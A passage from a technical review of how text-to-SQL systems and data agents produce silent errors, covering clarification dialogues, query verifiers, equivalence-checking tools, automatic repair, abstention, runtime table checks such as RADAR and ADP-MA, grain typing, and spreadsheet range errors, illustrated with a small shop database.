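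When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in the 600-task version in a fixed conversation format, and 17% when it could decide whether to ask the user, explore the database or consult the documentation. These results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about current models. In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 the clarification dialogues of two models that had done better, and its success rate rose considerably. GPT-5 could write the SQL once it had the right information, but it was worse at getting that information from the user. A model's score on ordinary text-to-SQL questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it asks users for missing information.

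Some simulated users reveal parts of the correct query that a real user wouldn't know. Huo and colleagues tested simulators with questions they should have refused to answer, and ordinary simulators failed in up to 67.4% of cases. The benchmark's own simulator classifies each question as one about a known ambiguity, another reasonable question or an improper one before replying. This reduced the failure rate to as little as 2.7%.

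The researchers also had human experts play the user on 100 tasks with seven models. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the improved simulator, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulator. Both figures are uncertain because only seven models were tested. The improved simulator can still distort results. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) found an apparent weakness in detecting ambiguities caused by missing documentation, but traced it to the simulator, which could assign only one label to each question.

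### How real people respond

The studies with real users are small. Zhao and colleagues recruited 11 data scientists, engineers and graduate students, all familiar with SQL, and gave them ten difficult questions. Participants answered an average of 2.18 clarification questions per task, and most found the mental effort low. In the second part, they could see the correct query and had to guide the system toward it, which they managed for about 90% of the questions. This shows that people can steer the system when they know exactly what they want, but people at work don't always know that.

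Participants wrote their own reply about 45% of the time instead of relying on the options. Two said the options were not exactly what they wanted. Some complained that the system repeated questions they had already answered, occasionally in a loop.

These replies suggest that the right reading may be missing from the list. When Liang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 155 questions, its suggested queries failed to reproduce 62 of the 208 expected results. Some of these failures were only differences in the columns, but others were real omissions. If the shop's system offered "all orders" and "all but pending orders", an owner who meant completed orders might choose the second as the closest match. The system would return $220, and the owner would trust it more for having answered a question. Ding and colleagues' AmbiSQL addresses this with an "Others" option for free text and an "Abstain"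 option for irrelevant questions.

Questions can also help people notice a choice they hadn't considered. In a 12-person study, Chan and colleagues found that PleaSQLarify's display of alternatives helped participants recognize interpretations they had not anticipated. One Sphinteract user reported that its questions suggested a better query even when the first one was decent.

But neither system can help if the user doesn't know the answer, which can happen with unwritten rules such as the definition of net new leads. The system would treat a guess as a confirmed answer, so letting the user send the question to whoever maintains the definition would be safer than forcing a choice.

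People who don't know SQL may also find it harder to check what the system did with their reply. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who do know SQL, warns that beginners would lack the checking methods its participants relied on. It adds that accepting a generated query and moving on is easy, especially when the user won't suffer the consequences of a wrong answer. Sphinteract's favorable results may therefore not apply to the people who depend most on these systems.

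### The effort of repeated questions

None of these studies followed people who used a clarification system every day, so it is unclear how soon users would tire of the questions. Sphinteract's sessions lasted one to two hours, and the participants had agreed to answer questions. A manager who needs a figure before a meeting may click the first option. AIR also takes about 40 seconds per request, mostly because its agents run one after another, though running some in parallel would reduce the delay.

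A system can ask users fewer questions by remembering their earlier replies. Ding and colleagues store replies by type of ambiguity and replace an old preference when a new reply contradicts it. AtomSQL, a system by Mazumder and Desai, runs several models on the same question, highlights the parts of their queries that differ, and uses the user's choices to personalize later results.

Remembered replies can also cause silent errors. The owner might choose completed orders when preparing the accounts, then ask for total sales a week later to gauge demand. A system that reused the first reply would return $180 instead of $270 without asking. Showing the remembered choice beside the figure, with a way to change it, would at least give the owner a chance to notice the error.

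## Generated tests and second-model review

Clarification questions can settle what the user wants, but the system can still write the wrong code. If the shop's owner confirms that only completed orders count and the query then joins `orders` to `items`, fan-out raises the result from $180 to $460. Without a reference query, a check has to rely on the question, the query and the database. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects a query on this basis.

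### Three ways to check a query

Alrashed and colleagues at Google compared three verifiers. In the simplest, which they call SQL critique, a model receives the question, the query and a description of the tables, and judges whether the query is correct. Many text-to-SQL systems already include a step like this. However, seeing the question may bias the model toward reading the query as a correct answer to it.

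Back-translation avoids this problem by hiding the question at first:

1. A model that has not seen the question translates the query into ordinary language.
2. Another model compares this translation with the original question and scores the match from 1 to 5.
3. The verifier rejects the query if the score is below 4.

Suppose the owner asked for the total of completed orders and the system wrote `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders`. The translation might be "What is the total amount of all orders?", and it's easy to notice that "completed" is missing. Fan-out is harder to catch this way. A query that joins `orders` to `items` and adds up the amounts could easily be translated as "What do all the orders add up to?", which would match a request for the total of all orders.

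The third verifier, synthetic execution, runs the query on a small test database. A model invents a few rows, works out the answer to the question from them without seeing the query, and compares its answer with the query's result. It can also start with an answer and invent rows that produce it. In the fan-out example, one $10 order with two items is enough to expose the error. The correct total is $10, but the query returns $20, so the verifier rejects the query.

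Alrashed and colleagues argue that inventing a few rows with a clear answer is easier for a model than writing flawless SQL. They prefer invented data because real databases are often too large for a model to read, and a random sample may contain no rows relevant to the question. The model can also deliberately include awkward cases, such as duplicates, zeros and missing values.

But invented data can hide a mismatch between the query and the real data. If the query filters for the status `'complete'` and the model invents orders with that status, the test passes even though the shop's table contains only `'completed'`. The researchers reduced this risk by giving the models example values from the columns. Checking the live table would show whether the status occurs there.

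### How many errors the verifiers caught

The researchers tested the verifiers on questions from the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. They paired each question with its reference query, labelled correct, and with a query from a strong text-to-SQL system, labelled correct only if its result matched the reference query's. A real system's mistakes make the test harder because they are more plausible than errors introduced at random. All the verifiers ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

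| Verifier | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SQL critique | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Back-translation | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Back-translation and synthetic execution | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

In the last two rows, the system accepts a query only if every verifier accepts it. The paper's main result, flagging 64% of errors, depends on combining all three checks, which also rejects about a third of the correct queries. SQL critique, the check that existing systems use most, missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

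The better checks are also slower. SQL critique took about 8 seconds per query, back-translation 41 and synthetic execution 51. Waiting that long may be acceptable for a figure in a board report, but someone exploring data would probably turn the checks off.

The researchers also examined 40 cases by hand, using back-translation and synthetic execution together. The wrong queries that passed often left out a requested column or loosened a filter, for example by changing AND to OR. The right queries that failed often computed the answer in an unexpected way or added a clean-up step not mentioned in the question.

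### Rejections that turned out to be right

The false rejection rates depend on the benchmarks' labels, because rejecting a reference query counts as a mistake even if that query is wrong. Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 reference queries. In 358 cases it accepted the text-to-SQL system's query for the same question, and in the other 709 it rejected both. Alrashed and colleagues checked 45 cases from each group by hand.

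They found a fault in the benchmark in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier had preferred the system's query, and in 20 of the 45 where it had rejected both queries. One question was about how many acres had burned in North Carolina, but the reference query filtered for New York. Another reference query counted the cities in Orange County, Virginia, without `DISTINCT`. It returned the right number for that county, but for Loudoun County it would have returned 36 instead of 16.

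Most of the remaining rejections were the verifier's mistakes. For example, for a question about the average height of superheroes, the model generated a table that recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average.

The paper's claim that flawed labels cause over two-thirds of failures comes from this sample. The reference query was wrong in 46.7% of the 90 cases, and the question was ambiguous in another 21.1%. However, the researchers sampled reference queries that their verifier had rejected, rather than failed answers. They also drew the same number of cases from each group, regardless of its size. After weighting by group size, they estimated that about 674 of the 1,067 cases were faulty, or 63%, with a 99% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 85%.

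The corrections make synthetic execution look much better. The researchers estimate that it rejects only about 4% of correct queries (99% confidence interval 1.8% to 8.6%) and catches about 59% of wrong ones (50% to 68%). On its own, it may catch nearly as many errors as all three checks appeared to catch together, with far fewer false rejections. The paper gives no corrected figures for the other verifiers, so the ranking could change. The estimate also relies on the researchers' own judgment of when their verifier was right.

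### Test data that separate two readings

A test can expose a wrong query only if the right query returns something different on the same data. Suppose the owner asks for "the average order value across our customers". One reading averages all the orders:

(100 + 50 + 80 + 40) ÷ 4 = $67.50

Another finds each customer's average first, which is $75 for Ana and $60 for Ben, and then averages those two figures:

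(75 + 60) ÷ 2 = $67.50

The results are identical, so either query would pass a test on the shop's own data. If Ana places another order for $20, the average order falls to $58.00. Her own average falls to $56.67, which makes the average of the two customers' averages $58.33.

A formula shows which data would separate the readings. If two customers have *n₁* and *n₂* orders, with averages of *a₁* and *a₂*, then:

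average order − average of customers' averages = (*n₁* − *n₂*) × (*a₁* − *a₂*) ÷ (2 × (*n₁* + *n₂*))

The results differ only if the customers have different numbers of orders and different averages. Ana and Ben started with two orders each, so the difference was zero regardless of what they had spent. If a model gives every invented customer two orders, its tests will never expose this error, however many customers it invents.

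*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) describes a system designed to produce more revealing test data. One model picks the relevant tables and columns, a second invents rows that suit the question, and a third scores the result for qualities such as variety and valid keys. If the average score is below 8 out of 10, the second model tries again, up to three rounds.

The researchers tested ten text-to-SQL systems and counted a query as correct only if it matched the reference query on both the original database and the invented one. Accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 14 percentage points. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, from 54 correct answers to 35. The full system's extra steps seem to help. On BIRD, the data it invented using GPT-4.1 mini lowered scores more than twice as much as data the same model invented in a single pass.

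Some of the newly failed queries may have been correct, because the comparison still assumed the reference query was correct. For about 18% of the BIRD questions, the reference query returned nothing on the invented database, which makes a poor test because many wrong queries would also return nothing.

### Programs that search for separating data

A program can also search for separating data systematically. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, present a tool that takes two queries and treats the database as a set of unknowns, as in algebra. It works in four steps:

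1. It represents each table as a few rows with unknown values.
2. It adds the database's rules, for example that no two orders share a number.
3. It expresses the result of each query in terms of the unknowns.
4. It uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for values that make the two results differ.

Suppose one query lists orders over $60 and another lists orders of at least $60. They return the same orders from the shop's table because none of its orders is for exactly $60. For a table with a single order of amount *x*, the results differ only if *x* ≥ 60 is true and *x* > 60 is false. The only solution is *x* = 60, so a table with one $60 order shows that the queries are different.

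VeriEQL can do the same for joins. In one of the paper's examples, two queries recommend web pages that a user's friends like, but one uses an inner join and the other a left join, so they return different results for a user who has no friends. In the paper's tests on 24,455 pairs of queries, VeriEQL settled 77%, compared with less than 2% for the best earlier tool of the same type.

When the solver finds no separating database, it has proved only that the queries agree on every database whose tables have at most a chosen number of rows. They may still differ on a larger one. For example, a search limited to two rows per table would find no difference between the two averages. With only two orders, either one customer placed both or two customers placed one each, and the averages are equal in both cases. With three orders, they can differ. If Ana spends $10 twice and Ben spends $40 once,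 the average order is $20 and the average of the two customers' averages is $25.

VeriEQL also treats text and dates as whole numbers, so it can't handle many operations on them. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) added support for these operations and used the search to reexamine ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD. The systems' measured accuracy was 11.3% to 14.2% lower than under the official test. For one question about how many male patients met certain conditions, the generated query and the reference query both returned 2. The search found that their results could differ, because one query counted patients and the other counted examinations.

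These tools compare two queries but can't show which one is right. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that when a generated query disagreed with the reference query, the reference query was often the wrong one. Without a reference query, a system could still compare two candidate queries for the same request. Data on which the two queries return different results would then show what the choice between them depends on.

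Some differences between queries don't matter in practice. The filters `status = 'completed'` and `status <> 'pending'` both give $180 in the shop, but a solver can generate a canceled order that makes their results differ. If the shop never records cancellations, the two queries will always agree, but the solver can still report a difference unless someone adds that restriction to the database's rules.

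### Models and learned scores as judges

Having a model judge a query directly would save the time spent inventing and running tests. On the 2,018 queries collected by Liu and colleagues, models from early 2025 judged correctness with an average accuracy of 75.16%. Guessing would score about 50%, since about half the queries are right. Even an imperfect judge can help people decide which queries to check. GPT-4o flagged reference queries in BIRD and Spider, and the researchers checked its suggestions by hand, confirming 106 new errors in BIRD and 16 in Spider.

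*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's opinion with evidence from the database. It uses 14 warning signs, such as a filter that matches no rows or a join between unrelated columns. Any of these can be a false alarm. The system estimates how reliable each sign is from how often that sign agrees with the others, so it doesn't need correct answers to learn from.

In one of their examples, a generated query was meant to count the women who had opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. It spelled the branch "jesenik", used "Female" where the data had "F", and matched client numbers with account numbers. It returned 0 instead of 26. Correcting only the branch and gender values would have given 23, a more dangerous answer because it is believable.

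*ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to recognize 12 types of error. The training examples included correct queries that the researchers had deliberately damaged and real model mistakes. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes each query by 67 features, such as whether it uses `DISTINCT` and whether its joins have support in the database. A simple statistical model turns the features into a score, which a reviewer can trace back to the evidence.

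The papers report different measures, but their figures can be converted to the same two rates. All four rows use BIRD questions, though the queries came from different systems.

| Judge | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering yes or no | 10% | about 5% |
| SQLens, on the same queries | 49% | about 24% |
| ErrorLLM | 76% | about 15% |
| TraceSQL | about 59% | about 35% |

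TraceSQL's result shows why the conversion is necessary. The paper reports an F1 score of 66.47%, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Shukla and colleagues calculate F1 for finding correct queries, so precision is the share of accepted queries that are correct, and recall is the share of correct queries that the judge accepts. In their test, 872 of 1,521 queries were correct. A judge that accepted every query would have 57.3% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of about 73%. TraceSQL's F1 score was lower, although it caught errors that such a judge would miss. Its score can't be compared with the F1 scores in the other two papers, which are for finding incorrect queries.

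ErrorLLM has the best figures in the table, but its training data also came from BIRD. It may do worse on a company's own tables or on errors outside its 12 types. These tests also mainly use older models, both to write the queries and to judge them. Newer models are probably better judges, but Alrashed and colleagues expect them to make subtler errors when they write queries.

### Automatic repair

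Once a verifier rejects a query, the system can try to fix it. In the study by Shen and colleagues, five repair methods fixed only 10.9% to 23.3% of the errors in queries written by GPT-3.5, and they also broke some correct queries. The most cautious method tried to repair only queries that crashed, returned nothing or returned missing values. It fixed 75 queries and broke 4. A method that reviewed every query fixed 137 but broke 55.

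More recent studies found the same problem. When Gong and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to debug its own BIRD queries without any information about errors, it fixed 22 and broke 21. SQLens, which gave the model a specific report for one error at a time and then compared the old and new queries, fixed 66 and broke 16.

Hong and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula, which in terms of query counts is:

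net gain = (wrong queries flagged × share fixed) − (right queries flagged × share broken)

Test results suggest that self-correction breaks nearly all the right queries it flags. In one test, a standard self-correction method flagged 331 of 1,534 queries written by GPT-4o. Of the flagged queries, 205 were wrong and 126 were right. The method fixed 162 of the wrong queries, but the total number of correct answers rose by only 36, so it must have broken about 126 right queries, which is all of the right ones it flagged. A model told to correct a query tends to change it, whether or not it contains an error.

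Repair therefore becomes riskier as the original queries improve, because a larger share of the flagged queries are already correct. The same self-correction method lowered the accuracy of a stronger system, OpenSearch-SQL, from 71.38% to 61.28%. ErrorLLM raised the original accuracy slightly, to 72.29%.

Repeated attempts can also make the verifier less reliable. Suppose a system always misreads a certain question, and each wrong query has a 36% chance of passing the check. If the system rewrites the query until one passes, the chance of accepting a wrong answer within three attempts is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. The actual chance would depend on how similar the attempts were, but limiting retries is sensible.

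### Declining to answer

Instead of repairing a rejected query, the system can withhold the answer and tell the user why. Researchers call this abstention. It turns a silent error into a visible failure, so the user can rephrase the question or consult an analyst.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A verifier that flags 64% of the wrong answers lets about 7 through. If it also rejects 10% of the 80 right answers, 72 remain, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 72), or about 9%. That 10% is an assumption. The rates that Alrashed and colleagues measured give a different picture:

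| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Answers withheld | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Flags 64% of wrong answers, rejects an assumed 10% of right ones | 7 | 72 | 21 | 9% |
| All three checks, as measured | 7 | 54 | 39 | 12% |
| Synthetic execution alone, corrected for bad labels | 8 | 77 | 15 | 10% |

With all three checks, 26 of the 39 withheld answers would have been correct. Synthetic execution alone looks like a better choice if the corrected estimates are accurate.

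The researchers also directly tested letting the system decline to answer. Without a verifier, their text-to-SQL system answered every question and was wrong 27% of the time. With all three checks, it answered 59.2% of the questions, and 16.9% of those answers were wrong. For every 100 questions, the user would get about 17 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong figure could easily do that much harm in a budget, but might not in a brainstorming session.

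As systems improve, the checks reject more correct answers for each error they catch. If only 5 of 100 answers were wrong, the three checks would catch about 3 of them and reject 31 correct ones. Users who repeatedly saw good answers withheld would probably look for a way around the verifier. An organization should measure false rejections on its own questions before it requires the checks.

### When the tester shares the misreading

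The main objection to all these methods is that a tester may misunderstand the question in the same way as the writer of the query. Suppose the owner asks for total revenue, meaning revenue from completed orders only, and the system writes a query that adds up all orders. Back-translation turns the query into "What is the total value of all orders?", and a reviewer that also takes revenue to mean all orders will accept it.

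Synthetic execution can fail in the same way. The model might create a completed order for $10 and a pending one for $5, then calculate the expected revenue as $15. The query returns $15, so it passes. The pending order would have exposed the error if the expected answer had been $10.

Alrashed and colleagues use a fresh copy of the model as the verifier and don't show it the writer's reasoning. This prevents the verifier from being led along by a faulty argument, but the two copies may still share assumptions from their training.

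The study's figures allow a partial test of the objection. If two verifiers missed errors independently, the share of errors that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. A higher share means they tend to miss the same errors.

| Pair of verifiers | Errors both would miss if independent | Errors both missed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL critique and back-translation | 51.0% | 60.3% |
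| SQL critique and synthetic execution | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| Back-translation and synthetic execution | 39.2% | 40.2% |

The two verifiers that only read the query miss many of the same errors. Synthetic execution has almost no missed errors in common with either of them, although all three use the same model. The objection to using the same model therefore applies more to a second reader than to a test that runs the code.

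However, these figures compare the verifiers with one another, not with the writer. All three checks together still passed 36% of the queries labelled wrong. Some of those queries were probably correct but mislabelled, and the study doesn't show how many of the others came from a misreading shared by the writer and the verifiers.

Gong and colleagues provide some evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged queries it had written as part of four text-to-SQL systems, giving either a yes-or-no answer or a probability. It caught 3% to 16% of the errors from three of the systems and 18% or 43% from the fourth, depending on the answer format. The researchers attribute the low rates to models' known tendency to favor their own output. But they didn't compare Claude with a judge from another company, and the errors may have been hard to spot.

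Using a different model as the reviewer might catch more of the mistakes particular to the model that wrote the transformation, but it would be less useful for catching violations of a company's unwritten rules.

It is more reliable to give the tester information that the writer lacked or ignored. A tester with the shop's written definition of revenue will calculate $10 for the invented orders and reject the query. The owner could also supply the expected answer by confirming that a completed order for $10 and a pending order for $5 make $10 in revenue. The owner doesn't need to know SQL to do this, and the system could reuse the test for every later query about revenue. Someone still has to think of including a pending order, but a program could suggest one by searching for data on which two candidate queries give different results.

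## Automatic checks on tables during a run

Some errors leave evidence in the tables, so software can catch them without knowing the right answer. For example, a row count can show that a join turned four orders into seven rows. These checks run on the real data between steps, so they can stop a bad table before later steps use it.

### Five basic checks

The shop's tables show what the most common checks catch and when they raise a false alarm:

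| Check | Error it exposes | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Row count before and after a join | Joining `orders` to `items` turns 4 rows into 7 | The owner wants one row per item |
| Unique key | `order_id` repeats in `items`, so a join on it will repeat orders | The next step only takes the largest amount, which repetition doesn't change |
| Share of missing values | A left join on the wrong key leaves the added columns mostly empty | Cho has never ordered, so her amount is correctly missing |
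| Filter values | `'complete'` doesn't occur in the `status` column | The owner asks about canceled orders, and there are none |
| Preserved total | The amounts add up to $270 before a join and $550 after it | A filter should lower the total |

Comparing row counts works best when a join should only add columns, because the count should then stay the same. But lost and repeated rows can cancel out. Joining the three customers to the three orders that have a status gives three rows, but Ana appears twice and Cho is missing. Counting distinct customers before and after the join reveals the loss.

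A uniqueness check can predict fan-out before the join runs. This query lists the order numbers that occur more than once in `items`:

```sql
SELECT order_id, COUNT(*)
FROM items
GROUP BY order_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The check returns orders 1 and 3, so a join on `order_id` would repeat both. The check has to cover the whole table, because `customer_id` repeats there but looks like a key among the completed orders, where each customer appears once.

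*Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes AI agents that load scientific tables into databases. One proposed design had the wrong key and would have loaded without an error, but it failed three checks before the system created any tables. In another dataset, the system examined only a sample and reported no missing values in a table that had 495.

The response to a failed check can also cause a silent error. When a key repeats, this system keeps the first row in the file and sets the others aside. If the shop had two rows for order 3, one for $80 and one for $85, its calculated revenue would depend on which row came first.

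Totals can also help to check filters. A filter and its opposite should together keep every row in the table. In the shop, `status = 'completed'` gives $180 and `status <> 'completed'` gives $50, for a sum of $230, which is $40 short of the full $270. The missing $40 belongs to order 4, which has no status.

### How many errors simple checks miss

Gong and colleagues measured how well individual checks worked on BIRD queries that several systems wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. For one system, CHESS, the check for filters that match no rows flagged 64 queries, and 52 of them were wrong. But CHESS wrote about 490 wrong queries, so the check missed almost 90% of them. A check for joins between unrelated columns was right at least 93% of the time, but it flagged no more than 14 queries from any system.

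In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) evaluated checks on the results of queries about two invented companies. The checks tested whether a query had applied the required filters and time period, and whether its result was empty or impossible. They rejected none of 140 correct queries. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a second set. Lee alone wrote the questions, data and rules, so the checks may raise more false alarms elsewhere.

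These results suggest that a failed check is strong evidence of an error, but passing is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### How RADAR checks each operation

RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues built to reduce silent errors, makes a data agent declare what it is doing in a form that software can check. The agent works through eight types of operation, and RADAR keeps a record of each one:

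| Operation | What the agent specifies | What RADAR records |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | A search for files | The matching file paths |
| Bash | A command for inspecting files | The output, and whether the command succeeded |
| Scan | A file to load as a table | The source, columns, row count and a preview |
| UnionScan | Several files to stack into one table | The source files and the table's details |
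| Probe | Columns to inspect | How often values occur, their range and the share missing |
| Query | SQL, its input tables and a name for the result | The result's columns, row count and visible rows |
| Python | Code, its inputs and a name for the output | Values, printed output and details of any files |
| Answer | The final result and its type | Whether the result has the required form |

Because each query names its input tables, RADAR can look up what the agent has already observed about them. Before a query runs, RADAR goes through its checks in the same way each time:

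1. It skips the check if the check doesn't cover this form of SQL.
2. It looks up the observations that the check needs, and skips the check if they are incomplete.
3. It rejects the query if the observations conflict with it, and returns the conflict, the evidence and some hints to the agent.
4. It runs the query if no check has rejected it.

The second step prevents many false alarms. Suppose a query contains `country = 'United States'`. If the agent has seen only a preview of the table, that value could still appear further down, so its absence from the preview proves nothing. RADAR rejects the query only if it has a complete list of the column's values. For a column *c* in table *T*, the condition is:

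Complete(*T*, *c*) ⇔ 0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

Here *d* is the number of different values in the column, not counting missing ones, and *τ* is the largest number of values that RADAR will list. *L* is the list that a Probe returned, |*L*| is its length, and set(*L*) is *L* without repeats. The column must have between 1 and *τ* different values, and *L* must contain each of them exactly once. In Yan and colleagues' example, the complete list is USA and Canada, so RADAR rejects `'United States'` and shows the agent the two actual values.

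In the shop, the complete list of `status` values would be "completed" and "pending", so RADAR would reject `status = 'complete'`. It would also reject `status = 'canceled'`, and the agent would have to conclude from the list that the shop has no canceled orders. But the check applies only to conditions with an equals sign, and the list leaves out missing values. The filter `status <> 'pending'` would therefore pass and silently drop order 4, whose status is missing.

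RADAR responds less strictly when a suspicious result could be right. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR inspects the values and keys involved and gives the agent its findings with the empty result. If a query combines two tables without a condition for pairing their rows, the agent must add one or state that the query should return every combination. This rule stopped the error that had turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

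In another case, an inner join dropped a whole year of data. The agent found the gap and repaired the join only because it chose to inspect the result.

### What RADAR caught and what it missed

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent behind the failure audit described earlier, on the same 1,054 tasks:

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Runs that delivered nothing | 84 | 24 |
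| Silent errors, as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, as a share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong data or scope, as a share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

In numbers of tasks, transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, while errors of data or scope fell only from about 171 to 161. So about 82 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided were transformation errors, and about 10 were errors of data or scope.

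Comparing a calculation with its own tables can reveal a faulty join, which changes row counts or leaves gaps, but it can miss a query that uses the wrong data. If the shop's owner asks for revenue, meaning completed orders, and the system adds up all four orders, the resulting $270 would pass every check in the first table above, because no rows disappear, no keys repeat and the total matches the table. Errors of data or scope made up about 56% of RADAR's silent errors, a larger share than for DS-STAR, so a person reviewing RADAR's results should first look at which data the agent used.

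Lee found a similar pattern on a final test of 80 questions. Lee's system returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were right, but the other 13 answered questions that the system should have declined or asked the user to clarify.

The checks account for only part of RADAR's improvement over DS-STAR, because RADAR also has a better way of finding and reading files. When Yan and colleagues turned off the checks, along with the feedback and automatic repairs that go with them, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead removed the improved file exploration, silent errors rose to 409, which suggests that it mattered at least as much as the checks.

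On KramaBench, RADAR took an average of 89 seconds per task, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and the whole set cost $1.16 instead of $3.47. RADAR did slightly worse on DABStep's 72 easy questions, with about four fewer correct answers.

### A 260-fold expansion

RADAR compares an operation with specific evidence about its inputs. A cruder method is to set a limit on how much any step may change a table. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, an IBM system whose monitor applies such limits after each step without calling a model.

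In one task, the system had to average a geomagnetic activity index from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no column names, so the generated code used the first row of measurements as names and joined the tables on these meaningless columns. The code ran, but in a trial on 100 rows the result was 260 times as large as it should have been, and the share of missing values in the join key rose by 45 percentage points.

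Both changes exceeded the monitor's limits. The system rewrote the join with the correct column names, and the next attempt passed. The system needed a model to repair the error but not to detect it, so such rules take little enough computation to run after every step.

The monitor issues a warning when a table loses at least 30% of its rows or grows by at least 500%, or when the share of missing values rises by at least 20 points. A loss of 90% is critical. Khurana tuned these limits on 30 tasks to balance missed errors against false alarms, but they would work badly in the shop:

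- The join between `orders` and `items` increases the number of rows by 75%, far below the limit, although it more than doubles the total.
- The correct filter for completed orders removes half the rows and causes a warning.
- A correct left join between `customers` and `orders` raises the share of missing amounts from 0% to 20%, which also causes a warning.

A better rule would depend on the purpose of the step. ADP-MA can also attach a contract to each step, such as a requirement that the number of rows stay the same or that a column have no repeated values. A contract requiring the same number of rows would catch the shop's fan-out immediately. But a model writes the contract, and if it gets the grain wrong, the contract may allow the extra rows.

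The monitor can fail to detect missing values when a source records them as numbers such as 9999.99. In a run of 105 tasks, such codes corrupted averages and totals and caused 18 failures. Khurana fixed this by adding a cleaning step to the code template.

False alarms can cause errors if the system acts on them. ADP-MA also has a model criticize each plan before the system writes code. On 100 simple database questions, turning off this criticism raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 68%. The model had flagged harmless possibilities, such as a filter returning nothing, and the resulting rewrites introduced new errors.

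### Tracking grain before any data arrive

Some checks need only the query and a description of the tables. Pillai's system for car-dealer data has a list of approved joins and flags all others. If a metric counts repair orders, the system also rejects a plain `COUNT(*)` on the table of order lines, because that would count each order once per line.

*Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) extends this idea by making grain part of a table's type. A type is a label that determines which operations make sense. For example, a programming language may not allow adding a date to a name. An engineer declares the grain of each source table and of the final table. A program then works out the grain after every step, without reading any data, and compares the last one with the grain declared for the final table.

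In the shop, a design that ends with the join between `orders` and `items` fails if the engineer has declared one row per order.

A `GROUP BY` at the end can hide an inflated total, as in the sales report described earlier, so the method also restricts the join. Its standard operation for adding columns accepts a second table only if each row of the first can match at most one row of the second. `items` doesn't qualify, but a table of item counts with one row per order does. The method also includes a join without this restriction, so the engineer still has to choose the right operation.

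The types also record how to read each table. One real pipeline looked up changed addresses in a table that kept every past version of each customer's record, so it also matched customers who had since moved away. Under Karayannidis's method, the engineer has to select the current version before treating the table as one row per customer. Experienced engineers had made both this mistake and the earlier one with deleted order lines. Claude Opus 4.8 also made both when given the same written specification without a formal design. But these are only two cases, chosen to illustrate the method.

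The method guarantees that if the source data meet the stated conditions, the output has the stated properties. The software generates queries to test the conditions on real data, including uniqueness checks like the one above. Someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. For example, if the engineer defines revenue as the sum of all orders, a result of $270 satisfies the specification.

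The underlying theory from Karayannidis helps less with lost rows, because an inner join that drops Cho doesn't change the grain of the other rows.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the version. The strictest version uses computer-checked proofs. The version now in use at a company relies on a Claude-based tool that writes up its evidence for a person to review. Karayannidis has not yet published measurements of how many errors either version prevents.

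### A spreadsheet without ranges

A correct spreadsheet formula can also become wrong when someone changes the table. Suppose the shop's four orders are in a spreadsheet and `=SUM(B2:B5)` totals them at $270. If someone enters a fifth order for $20 directly below them, the formula still returns $270 instead of $290. Excel shows a warning, but neither Excel nor Google Sheets extends the range.

*Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) presents a spreadsheet system that prevents this error by removing such ranges. A formula can refer only to a single cell, a whole row or a whole column, so `SUM(amount)` always includes the new order. Kale also gives each row a permanent hidden ID, so a formula that refers to a particular order still refers to it after someone sorts the table.

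The researchers gave 25 people four tasks that involved changing a spreadsheet. Twelve used Google Sheets and 13 used Kale. For each change, the table shows how many people left the kind of error it can cause. It excludes people who ran out of time or whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the problem.

| Change to the spreadsheet | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Adding classes at the start and end of a list | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
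| Adding students to a gradebook | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting the gradebook | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting a table that contains named cells | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Adding a project to an average over part of a row | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Moving rows | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copying a formula down a column | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

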